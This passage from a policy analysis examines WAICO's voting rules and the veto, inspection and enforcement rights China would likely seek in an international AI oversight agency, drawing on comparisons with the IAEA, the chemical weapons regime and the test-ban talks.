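It is unclear whether WAICO could ever bind its members. Magliveras suggests that it might produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a further treaty, and that the UN could then hardly ignore the organisation. However, WAICO's functions are to align, coordinate and build consensus, which suggests that it was not meant to legislate. If a majority of WAICO's Council declared a safety standard binding, an objecting member could say that it had never agreed to this, as China said when the chemical weapons inspectorate's members gave its staff a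 new power in 2018. WAICO would have no way to make that member comply.

WAICO is limited to civilian AI, which removes another reason for China to want a veto. China has been wary of even non-binding commitments on military AI, and in 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint for the responsible use of military AI at a conference in Seoul. An agency with inspectors would have to decide whether a given data centre was civilian, but WAICO can avoid that question because it doesn't inspect data centres.

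The membership rule also in effect excludes Taiwan without mentioning it, because only states can join and none of the first 37 signatories has diplomatic relations with Taipei. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, admits separate customs territories, which is how Taiwan joined. WAICO's Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Companies can give money but can't vote, which fits Beijing's view that governments should make the rules.

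### How many members can block a decision?

A single member can delay a WAICO decision but can't block it. The Council first seeks consensus, so one objection is enough to prolong the talks, but the Council can vote once "every effort has been exhausted". The chair will presumably have some influence over when that point is reached, though the Council has yet to define the chair's powers in its rules of procedure.

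The number of members needed to block a decision depends on how many attend. The table assumes that everyone present votes yes or no. It covers the minimum of three members, the 29 original signatories, the 37 that had signed by the end of July, and the 38 that China counted in November.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Members who can then block | Votes needed if all attend | Members who can then block |
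|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision, and that in an organisation of three members a single vote could be enough. Both figures are possible only if some of the members present abstain and abstainers don't count as voting. If 20 of 29 members attend and one abstains, 19 votes remain, and two-thirds of 19 rounds up to 13. If two of three members attend and one abstains, the other can decide alone. With more abstentions, the 29-member Council could decide with fewer than 13 votes, and in principle one vote in favour and 19 abstentions would be enough. The IAEA doesn't count abstainers as voting, so these are real possibilities, though rather unlikely ones.

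Opponents can also block a decision by staying away. The quorum is 26 of the 38 members, so 13 absences are enough. If every member attended, 13 votes against would also block the decision, so a boycott helps opponents only when other members are already absent.

If all 38 members voted, China would need 12 partners to block, and it could probably find them. Eight other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had signed by the end of July: Russia, Belarus, Iran, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Cambodia, Laos, Cuba and Nicaragua would bring the total to 12.

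An earlier vote gives a rough idea of how friendly this membership is to China. Twelve of WAICO's signatories sat on the UN Human Rights Council in October 2022, when Western governments asked for a debate on Xinjiang. Ten of them, including China, voted against the debate, and Brazil and Malaysia abstained. Under WAICO's rule, China's side would have won that vote 10 to 0.

But China lobbies unusually hard on Xinjiang, and many governments oppose any resolution against an individual country. Members might divide quite differently over a technical standard that favoured Chinese firms. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have disputes with China in the South China Sea, and Brazil and Indonesia have technology policies of their own. Thirteen such governments could block a Chinese proposal they disliked.

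The formula has the same weakness for China as those of the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization. Many governments that sympathise with Beijing would rather abstain than vote with it, and abstentions in WAICO would do nothing to protect China. The rule also protects China less than the one it wanted for test-ban inspections, which required approval from two-thirds of the whole Executive Council. Beijing either did not expect to be in the minority or did not think that losing a vote would do it much harm.

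### Who has joined, and who has ratified?

The original signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July, at a meeting with a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

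SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but they have only about two-fifths of its people. The list leaves out nearly every country apart from China that builds advanced models or makes advanced chips. India, a member of both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, is not on it, and neither are Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

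China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founders to approve it. The agreement then needed two more ratifications to take effect.

The low threshold gives the first few members a great deal of influence. Magliveras worries that WAICO might start with three members and amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. Even a short period with so few members could matter, because the Council has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. By ratifying early, China made sure it would take part in those decisions. It would have no veto, since the other two members could outvote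 it, but they would probably be governments that had ratified quickly because they were close to Beijing. Countries that joined later could try to change the rules, but they would need two-thirds of the votes unless everyone agreed.

### Influence without extra votes

Hosting an organisation gives a government advantages beyond its vote. Local staff are easier to recruit, and the host's officials can visit more easily. The host also usually helps with buildings and running costs. WAICO's Secretariat will carry out the Council's decisions, and in most organisations the secretariat also prepares the papers on which members vote. Its leadership was still undecided when SESEC described the organisation after the July signings. The choice of its first head will show whether WAICO follows the pattern of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), whose two presidents have both been Chinese.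 China should find it harder to keep the Council chair, because the choice of chair must take geography into account.

The Council sets members' annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and can also consider their level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten ordinary classes, the highest of which pays 50 units, and one class for the least developed countries, which pay half a unit. A large economy therefore pays at most 100 times as much as a very poor one. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model.

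One likely reason is that the UN's ordinary scale would have looked awkward for an organisation that presents itself as a joint project of developing countries, because China would have provided most of its income. China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget, and WAICO's other members pay much less. By a rough calculation, if members paid WAICO in the same proportions, China would owe about three-quarters of the compulsory contributions. With postal classes, China's compulsory share should be much smaller.

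China can still give more voluntarily. WAICO may accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves the gifts and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. Because 13 of the 38 members could refuse the money, they have some protection against a donor that wants to buy a programme. But few of them seem likely to refuse free computing power or training, and a Chinese company that offered it would need only the usual majority.

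Much of China's spending won't pass through the Council. At the July conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. These are national programmes, so Beijing can decide who benefits without asking WAICO's members. A government that hopes for a cooperation centre therefore has some reason not to vote against China.

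WAICO's task of matching supply with demand suggests the same. China has AI models, chips and engineers to offer, while SESEC notes that most other members have limited technological capabilities. China's money bought it votes in the AIIB, but in WAICO its money and technology might make other members reluctant to vote against it.

Supporters emphasise access. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi said the organisation answered "the call of the Global South", and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The voting rules lend this argument some support. Lesotho has the same vote as China in WAICO, unlike in the Security Council,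 the International Monetary Fund or the AIIB. The Western-led groups that write AI principles don't generally offer it a vote.

Critics focus more on WAICO's influence than on its votes. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak research institute, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He thinks that even if WAICO doesn't replace existing forums, China can use it to make its own approach seem normal, and members can then promote that approach elsewhere. Caster thinks the approach amounts to state control of information. He also concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspirational than effective.

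Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, doubts that WAICO is mainly about writing rules. It looks to her like an umbrella for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents, and thinks WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The 38 founders make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, a useful start for a resolution but far from a majority. Blablová also thinks better safety testing within WAICO could help everyone who uses Chinese models, since studies have found some leading ones easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western models.

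The influence China gains from the technology will depend partly on whether its companies can afford to keep supplying it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out in the same collection that downloadable models spread quickly but earn little. They also create less dependence than the critics tend to assume. A government that already has a copy can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, though it would miss later versions and might lose technical support.

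### Why did China do without a veto?

China's strong position in WAICO is not enough to explain why it has no veto there. It may not need one, because it has the headquarters, the most money and technology to offer, and enough friendly members to block a proposal it dislikes. But China had largely the same advantages in the AIIB and still kept its blocking share. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has its secretariat in Beijing and works by consensus, so China can block decisions there too.

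The other explanation is that WAICO can't do anything to China that China would need a veto to stop. Its Council can't send inspectors, declare a violation or cut off chips. At most, a hostile majority could adopt a standard or statement that China dislikes, and China could ignore it. The comparison with the AIIB supports this view, because China has a veto over the bank's major decisions, which affect large amounts of Chinese capital. The mediation organisation in Hong Kong also supports it, because China joined that at little risk too.

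WAICO's lack of power may explain why China was relaxed about its voting rules, but it doesn't follow that China would demand a veto in every organisation with power. China joined the World Trade Organization and the chemical weapons treaty without a veto, although both have real power over it. In both cases China accepted risks in return for something it wanted, and other states had too much bargaining strength for it to dictate terms.

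Neither explanation accounts for the fallback vote. China could have proposed consensus with no vote, as in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It probably included one because WAICO is its own project. A state wants a veto when it fears what an organisation might do, but if it wants the organisation to produce results, other members' vetoes are the greater risk. The two-thirds rule prevents a single member from blocking a decision, as India blocked a joint statement by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's defence ministers in Qingdao.

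The drafters may also have thought less about the voting rules than this implies. Many international treaties have parties seek consensus first and, if that fails, decide by a qualified majority of those present and voting. The UN climate convention uses a version of this rule for amendments. Officials who wanted an uncontroversial text could have borrowed the wording.

The need to recruit members probably mattered as well. China's economy is nearly twice as large as the combined economies of the other 36 countries that had signed by the end of July. If votes had followed economic size, China would have had well over half of them, and the other members would have had little reason to think of the organisation as theirs. A veto reserved for China would have been hard to defend after years of Chinese speeches about sovereign equality. Beijing gave up little by choosing equal votes, which made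 it easier to attract governments that distrust institutions run by great powers.

WAICO's lack of power over its members is the more convincing of the two main explanations, because it fits the contrast with the AIIB. The friendly setting helps explain why China was comfortable with majority voting when it could have chosen consensus. The agreement counts against the idea that China insists on special voting rights wherever it is strong enough to get them. It is good evidence of what China will accept when an organisation admits members, approves budgets and coordinates voluntary standards, but we can infer little from it about what China would accept from inspectors.

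A proposal to let WAICO check whether members follow its standards would be a better test. If China let the Council adopt it by a two-thirds vote, that would show confidence in its majority. If China insisted on consensus for that decision alone, it would look as though it had conceded equal votes in July 2026 because nothing important depended on them.

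## Which decision rights would China seek in an AI agency that can inspect and enforce?

Unlike WAICO, an AI agency with inspectors could send people into Chinese data centres, rule that China had broken the treaty, and impose a penalty for the violation. China would probably insist on a veto over penalties and treaty amendments. It would probably settle for a rule that lets about a third of the board block on-demand inspections and findings of violation. On most other matters, it would accept votes that it could lose.

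The table assumes a treaty that both China and the United States join, with a board of 35 governments like the IAEA's. If the United States stayed out, China would almost certainly refuse all inspectors. The demands listed are those China would still insist on late in the talks; its opening position would often be stricter. The percentages are judgements, and they are lowest where China's past votes support different predictions.

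| Power | China's likely demand | Main evidence | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | States only, and no seat for Taiwan | Two lone vetoes over Taiwan; the AIIB's eligibility clause | 95% | China signs a treaty that lets Taiwan join without Beijing's approval |
| Board seats | A lasting seat without election, and more seats for developing countries | Its IAEA seat; its position on Security Council reform | 90% | China agrees to stand for election |
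| Head and staff | A say over who becomes head, and a senior post for a Chinese national | Its objection to Rolf Ekéus in 2000; its posts at the IMF and World Bank | 75% | A simple majority picks the head and China asks for no post |
| Budget | A two-thirds vote | IAEA and WAICO rules | 70% | China insists on consensus |
| Standards | A majority or two-thirds vote, with no duty to follow a standard it has not accepted | WAICO's rules; its 2018 complaint at the OPCW | 80% | China accepts binding standards by majority, or demands a veto over voluntary ones |
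| Routine inspection | Visits to declared civilian sites only | Its IAEA agreement; visits to its chemical plants | 75% | China refuses all visits, or opens military sites |
| Inspection on demand | Approval by two-thirds of the whole board, and limits on what inspectors see | The test-ban talks; the Covid-19 investigation | 65% | China insists on consenting to each visit, or lets visits go ahead unless the board stops them |
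| Finding of violation | Inspectors report facts; two-thirds of the whole board judges | Its votes on Syria and Iran | 60% | China accepts a simple majority of votes cast, or holds out for a veto |
| Penalties | Only the Security Council can impose them | Its doctrine on sanctions; the North Korea veto of 2022 | 85% | China accepts penalties that start automatically or by a board vote |
| Chips and technology | A promise that members in good standing can buy them | Its 2023 AI initiative; officials' speeches | 60% | China joins while US export controls stay in place and the treaty is silent on them |
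| Treaty amendment | No new duty without China's agreement | The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties | 85% | China lets two-thirds of members bind everyone |

### Taiwan, seats and staff

An agency that wanted to keep track of AI chips would have to work with Taiwan's factories, whether or not Taiwan was a member. The IAEA faced a similar problem with Taiwan's nuclear sites. It stopped recognising Taipei in December 1971, but its inspectors still visit the sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and it describes its dealings with Taipei as non-governmental. Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated this arrangement ever since. It would probably tolerate the same one for chip factories, as long as nothing in the treaty treated Taipei as a government.

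The drafters could not postpone the question. Xi Jinping raised both AI security and Taiwan when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

A board seat should be the easiest demand to meet, because any rule that designated the most advanced countries would include China. China would also want many elected seats for developing countries, partly on principle and partly because it would need their votes to block anything. But it could not count on those votes. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay highly critical of Beijing's aims, Basu (2026) argued that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively and are unlikely to adopt China's whole vision of AI governance. Many of them have since joined WAICO, but WAICO cannot inspect anyone, so joining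 it is an easy way to please China.

China's influence over the agency's staff could matter more than its vote. The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar about a third of the most experienced inspectors working on its programme. Few people understand how companies train the largest models, and many of them have worked for American companies. If China could reject individual inspectors, it could weaken an inspection it lacked the votes to stop.

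China's interests are hardest to read in the budget row. It would rather pay less, and a small budget means few inspectors. In the UN General Assembly's budget committee, which by custom decides by consensus, China and Russia have pushed to cut money for human rights investigations. China might therefore want budget decisions made by consensus as a quiet way to restrain an AI agency. The 70% figure is based on China's acceptance of two-thirds votes on money in both the IAEA and WAICO.

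### Who can stop an inspection?

China has a decent record on routine inspections. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access. But China's version mainly requires it to report nuclear dealings with other countries, far less than is required of states without nuclear weapons. China would probably seek a similar bargain on AI, joining the common system but with lighter obligations.

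China's position on inspections on demand is harder to predict because it has accepted two opposite rules. The chemical weapons treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, while the test-ban treaty requires a vote to approve one. China would almost certainly prefer an approval vote for data centres, because a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easier to steal than anything in a chemical plant. An inspector could copy in minutes what a company had spent billions to produce.

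Chinese officials have said little in public about inspecting AI. They talk mostly about fairness, the UN and agreement among states. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called in September 2026 for a global framework built on "broad-based consensus". Guo also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

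Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement in Venice with Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers. They proposed international funds to develop verification methods that protect secrets, which governments might eventually use to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The signatories do not speak for Beijing, but such methods, if they worked, would weaken its best argument for refusing inspectors.

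In a hypothetical case set in 2030, electricity records suggest that a data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China, is using three times as much power as its operator declared. The United States suspects a secret training run and asks the agency to send inspectors. On the 35-seat board, 20 governments vote in favour, China and five others vote against, and nine abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result | Who can stop the inspection |
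|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state veto, held by China | A majority, and no vote against from China | Blocked | China alone |
| Consensus | No objection | Blocked | Any of the 35 |
| Two-thirds of all 35 seats | 24 | Blocked, four votes short | Any 12 that vote no, abstain or stay away |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 18 of 26 | Approved | 9 votes against if nine members abstain; 12 if everyone votes |
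| Simple majority of votes cast | 14 of 26 | Approved | 13 votes against if nine members abstain; 18 if everyone votes |

If the two-thirds rule counts all seats, China has already blocked the request, because the nine abstentions work like votes against it. If the rule counts only votes cast, the request passes, though China could block it by persuading three supporters or five of the nine abstainers to vote no. Under a simple majority, China has almost no chance, because the request would pass by 20 to 15 even if all nine abstainers voted no.

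The IAEA's 35-member board has made three decisions against Iran since June 2025, with 19, 19 and 23 votes in favour. All three passed easily, but they would have failed if the board had required two-thirds of its whole membership, or 24 votes. The September 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short. China asked for the same two-thirds threshold in the test-ban talks, so it is the most likely compromise between a veto and an ordinary majority.

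It would give China only partial protection. In 2022 the IAEA board passed two resolutions criticising Iran, by 30 to 2 and 26 to 2, and only China and Russia voted against them. China is a much more important trading partner than Iran, so more governments would probably abstain in a case against China. But if the evidence were strong and the danger frightening, China might well have fewer than eleven partners.

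The treaty would also have to specify whether an accused state can vote. The chemical weapons treaty excludes both the accuser and the accused from the decision. If the AI treaty did the same, China could not veto an inspection of itself, and a consensus rule would protect it only if another member objected. Under the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule, 27 of the 35 members would have to vote to stop the Guizhou inspection, and only six members opposed the inspection.

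The drafters could also give China an effective veto without calling it one. According to Forethought, a substantive decision in the council of the International Seabed Authority needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of each of several groups of members. If an AI agency put the two members with the most computing power in their own group and required a majority of that group, China and the United States could each block a decision alone. In a group of four, China would need one partner to do so.

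Delay could serve China nearly as well. At Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, Washington at first needed the support of members with 12.5% of the votes to pass an important decision. After 60 days, Forethought notes, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which Washington could meet without any European support, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not prevent it. An operator with 60 days' warning of an inspection could finish a training run, move the model elsewhere and delete the records, so the deadline for voting on an inspection might matter as much as the majority required.

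### From a finding to the Security Council

The IAEA does not have to impose heavy penalties itself because it can send a case to the Security Council. The route has five steps:

1. Inspectors report what they cannot explain to the director general, who passes it to the board.
2. The board decides by a simple majority of votes cast whether the state has failed to comply. It does not need proof that the state diverted nuclear material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it can report a state to the Council because the agency is unable to verify that nothing is missing.
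3. The board calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice it may wait months between the finding and the report, as it did with Iran.
4. The Council decides whether to put the case on its agenda. This is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and which no permanent member can veto.
5. The Council decides what to do. Sanctions need nine votes and no permanent member against.

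China could lose at each of the first four steps and still veto sanctions at the fifth, even if it were the accused. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but it does not have to abstain on enforcement measures.

A North Korean case in 1993 went through almost every step from inspection to enforcement. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites, relying partly on American satellite photographs, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions. In May the Council asked North Korea to cooperate, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Council imposed no sanctions, and the inspectors never got into the two sites.

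This history supports the view that China could accept a board without a veto. It already sits on the IAEA Board of Governors, which has no veto, and has stayed despite losing votes there for more than thirty years. China would also have a strong reason not to insist on a second veto, because asking for one would annoy the developing countries whose votes it needs, while relying on its existing Security Council veto would not.

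The counterargument is that a finding can hurt China before the Council acts. Other governments could use it to justify imposing their own sanctions and restricting Chinese AI companies. It would be hard to call such measures arbitrary once an international board had ruled that China was hiding a dangerous project. China also behaves as if findings matter. It voted against the finding on Iran in June 2025, even though a finding by itself imposes no sanctions. The attacks that followed critical reports on Iraq and Iran also gave governments a reason to fear a finding.

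The stronger argument depends on how penalties are imposed. If only the Council can impose them, China can veto the worst outcome, and it would probably bargain for a higher voting threshold on findings without making a veto over them a condition of joining. If a finding automatically cut off chip supplies, or let other members do so, China's Council veto would be useless, and it would want to be able to block the finding itself. The 60% in the table assumes that only the Council can impose penalties. If penalties were automatic, China would more likely than not demand a veto or a consensus rule on the agency's board.

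### Chips and amendments

A cut in chip supply would worry China more than any other penalty, because the United States already restricts that supply. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

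China would therefore have an obvious reason to ask for the right to buy chips in return for accepting inspectors. Its officials already make the moral case for sharing technology. In September an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, warned a workshop of representatives from 37 countries against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, promising members access to peaceful nuclear technology. But exporting countries have still refused many sales, so Chinese negotiators would probably want a more specific promise.

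China may care less about this than it seems, though. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 because China was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Still, a government determined to stop depending on American chips might not give up much for a right to buy them.

There is fairly clear evidence that China would want a veto over amendments. It helped negotiate the chemical weapons treaty and the test-ban treaty, both of which let any member block changes to the main text. An amendment needs support from a majority of members and no votes against. The IAEA's statute lets two-thirds of members adopt amendments that bind the rest, but China joined 27 years after the agency began work.

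This veto would not cover every treaty change. Under the chemical weapons treaty, members can change technical and administrative parts of the annexes by a simpler procedure, and a two-thirds vote can settle any objection. An AI treaty would probably put its computing thresholds in such an annex, because they would soon be out of date. Lowering a threshold could bring hundreds more Chinese data centres under inspection without a formal amendment, so China would have reason to fight over what goes into the annex.

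### What published proposals would give China

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give China more than it needs according to the forecast, because China could refuse an inspection in Guizhou without any other country's support. But the United States could do the same at home, and an agency that needed permission to inspect the two leading AI powers would be of doubtful use. China might prefer to give up a veto over inspections in China if that would get inspectors into American laboratories.

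Most other designs would give China less control over decisions. Inspections under the Uppsala proposal would be automatic, so China would have no vote to block. They might still appeal to Beijing if it trusted the sensors, because they would not depend on American intelligence. Belfield's plan to let only compliant countries import advanced chips would conflict with the forecast on penalties. China could hardly accept the American voting majority in Forethought's joint AI project.

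China would object in principle to Chesterman and Hall's coalition of willing states, which would start without it. But China joined the WTO and the IAEA once membership was valuable enough, even though others had written the rules long before. If the coalition controlled something China needed, China might complain about the process and then negotiate the terms of entry.

The oldest proposal of this kind, the United States' Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority and removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. A UN commission approved the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Council never adopted it. An AI treaty that tried to bypass China's veto would probably fail for the same reason.

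According to the study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a major power would negotiate an effective veto. The forecast is the same for penalties and amendments, but China's conduct in the test-ban talks suggests that it would settle for less than a veto over inspections and findings.

### Where the talks stand

Nobody is negotiating an agency with inspectors yet. China and the United States have agreed to talks with each other that are modest in form and content.

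During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next round was due in November, and neither side seems to have published anything about it since. The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

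According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, as a call for AI to always remain under human control. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

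Each government in the dialogue can decline to agree, which gives China in practice what a veto would give it in an agency. The dialogue involves no votes, inspectors or penalties.

The United States is a larger obstacle to a UN agency than China. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When Trump agreed to the incident channel a year later, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Basu notes that the diplomatic part of the administration's AI plan focused mostly on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

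The United States may also be trying to keep its partners out of Chinese-led groups. In August 2026 reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not belong to "duplicative" initiatives. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that all countries had the right to choose their partners and called for respect for their "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If Washington imposed this restriction, China would have one more reason to demand that any agency be open to every state.

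China says it still wants the UN to be the main channel. In September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue meant that China had moved towards the American approach. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reported that Guo repeated the UN position and called the dialogue an important path as well. China can easily hold both positions while neither the UN nor the dialogue has any power over it. If Washington offered a serious agreement outside the UN, Beijing would have to choose, and its decision to found WAICO outside the UN suggests it would be flexible.

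Britain has proposed something between the two. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that nations must agree on a core principle, that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to make this the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The agreement, called the Manchester Compact, would also cover incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government's AI Security Institute had warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

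The G20, which includes China, the United States and Russia, works by consensus, so China could block or dilute the Compact. China does not appear to have responded publicly. Its most relevant statement came nearly four weeks before the announcement, when spokesperson Mao Ning rejected British warnings about Chinese cyberattacks using AI. Mao said that new international rules on such risks should be made under the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

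China should find the principle of human control easy to accept, since Xi endorsed it in Shenzhen, and it has already agreed to report incidents to Washington. Under this forecast, independent checks would be harder to agree on. China would probably accept them if each government could appoint its own checkers, but would probably object if a foreign or international body could examine Chinese models without China's consent.

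### What could change China's demands?

A deal with Washington would change China's demands most. If the two governments agreed on limits and on how to verify them, they might present a finished text to other countries and reserve the important decisions for themselves. China would then need developing countries' votes much less, and would probably ask for an explicit veto because the United States would be asking for one too. A veto would be hard to reconcile with China's speeches about sovereign equality, but it has managed the same difficulty in the Security Council for 55 years.

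Such a deal does not look close. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts told CNA that new chip controls, an unfinished tariff agreement and changing politics in Washington could strain relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). If relations broke down, China would be more likely to insist on consenting to each inspection, because it would expect the United States to use every one against it.

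A serious AI accident would push governments to act quickly, but perhaps not to accept inspections. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted treaties within five months on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims. China joined both but refused to be bound by their procedures for settling disputes. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. The US-China incident channel resembles the 1986 treaties, and after an AI accident governments would probably strengthen that channel before they agreed to any inspections.

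China's demands would also depend on where the accident happened. If an American company caused it, China might push for inspections on demand and a low voting threshold, since the inspectors would be going to the United States. If it happened in China, the Covid-19 investigation suggests that Beijing would control access tightly and dispute any finding of blame. A treaty signed before either accident would have to work in both cases, which is a good reason to negotiate the rules before anyone knows where an accident will happen.

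A change in who leads in AI would have less predictable effects. If China moved ahead, it would care less about buying chips and more about blocking standards that slowed it down, so it would want roughly what the United States wants now. If it fell further behind, it would gain more from inspecting American laboratories than it lost by admitting inspectors to its own, but it might suspect that any limit on training would make its disadvantage permanent. The Soviet Union was in that position in 1946, when it refused the American plan and went on building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.
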